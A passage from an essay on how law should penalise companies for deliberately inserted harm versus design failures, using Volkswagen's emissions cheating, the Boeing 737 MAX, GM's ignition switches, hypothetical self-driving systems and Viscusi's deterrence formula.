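Pollution does the same harm whether it comes from a Volkswagen programmed to detect the emissions test or from another car that passed because the test was easy. A regulator trying to save lives should therefore measure emissions on ordinary roads, whatever the manufacturers intended. The EU began requiring such tests for new models in 2017. Punishing Volkswagen more severely than other manufacturers can still make sense, because regulators can't protect people if companies feel free to falsify the tests.

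### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a different kind of case. Boeing added a control function, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically, and let it rely on a single sensor. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled American regulators about when MCAS could operate, which led the regulators to leave it out of training requirements and pilots' manuals. The omission helped Boeing avoid expensive simulator training for pilots.

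MCAS had a legitimate purpose, to make the plane handle more like earlier 737s, and nobody at Boeing wanted it to cause a crash. The criminal case against Boeing, like the one against Volkswagen, concerned fraud. A judge dismissed it in November 2025 after Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion. The deception was deliberate, but the lethal behaviour was a design failure, so the plane is closer to System D than to System B. The comparison with System D is still imperfect, because it isn't clear that anyone at Boeing knew the design would kill people.

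### Why punish inserted harm when total harm is low

If courts judged System B's company only by its overall effect on deaths, the company would owe nothing. It could add more lethal routines and still owe nothing, as long as its cars stayed safer than human drivers. Making the driving software safer would increase the number of people the company could kill without penalty.

Punishing companies for deliberately inserting harmful code closes this loophole without discouraging useful technology, because a company can avoid the penalty by not writing lethal routines. A penalty for every death, including accidental ones, might keep System A's company from launching its cars, and 1,000 more people would then die each year.

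Secrecy is a reason for a larger penalty. Viscusi uses a standard formula from the economics of deterrence:

penalty for each death = value of a statistical life ÷ chance of being caught

If a life is valued at $9.1 million, a company that is certain to be caught should pay $9.1 million for each death. If its chance of being caught is only 1 in 10, it should pay $91 million. System B's routine kills 100 people a year, so the penalties would be $910 million and $9.1 billion for each year of operation. The higher figure is probably closer to what deterrence requires, because the deaths look like accidents.

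Actual fines have sometimes been much smaller. In 2014, GM paid $35 million, the legal maximum at the time, for failing to report its faulty ignition switches. This was about $2.7 million for each of the 13 deaths documented by then, less than a third of the value of a statistical life. By contrast, Volkswagen's $4.3 billion in American penalties was about eight times the value of the 59 estimated deaths, which would fit a 1 in 8 chance of being caught. The courts didn't calculate it that way, and the penalties also covered fraud and other harms. But a low chance of being caught is plausible, because Volkswagen had cheated for years before a small university team happened to test its cars.

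People may also value protection from hidden defects more highly than ordinary safety improvements. In one survey Viscusi describes, shoppers would pay an extra $1.04 for a bottle of insecticide that reduced the risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. When a new version raised the risk by only 1 in 10,000, 77 percent refused to buy it, and the others wanted an average discount of $2.86. This could justify penalties above the usual value of a statistical life, but Viscusi is cautious about that conclusion because the shoppers may have been overreacting to a new danger.

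The formula suits companies better than people who intend to kill. It assumes that the offender weighs gains against losses, and that some risks are worth taking if the gain is large enough. System B's routine has no benefit that could justify permitting it, and a malicious designer might willingly pay a fine to kill strangers. Prison can at least keep that person away from the software. Fines have more effect on executives who might order such a routine for profit or neglect to check their programmers' work.

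Harsh penalties can also make companies avoid finding out about dangers. Viscusi suspects that car makers learned from the lawsuits over Ivey's memo and similar studies not to put such analyses in writing. By the time of the ignition-switch scandal, GM was telling employees to avoid the word "defect", and its managers had a habit, called the "GM nod", of all agreeing in a meeting that something should be done and then not doing it.

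This is a serious objection to punishing every known bug severely, because engineers who look for bugs will know about more of them. It applies less to someone who inserts a lethal routine and so already knows about it. But a company that fears ruin if it finds a rogue employee's code might decide not to search. Legislators could reduce that risk by punishing the employee severely but treating the company leniently if it finds the code, reports it at once and removes it.
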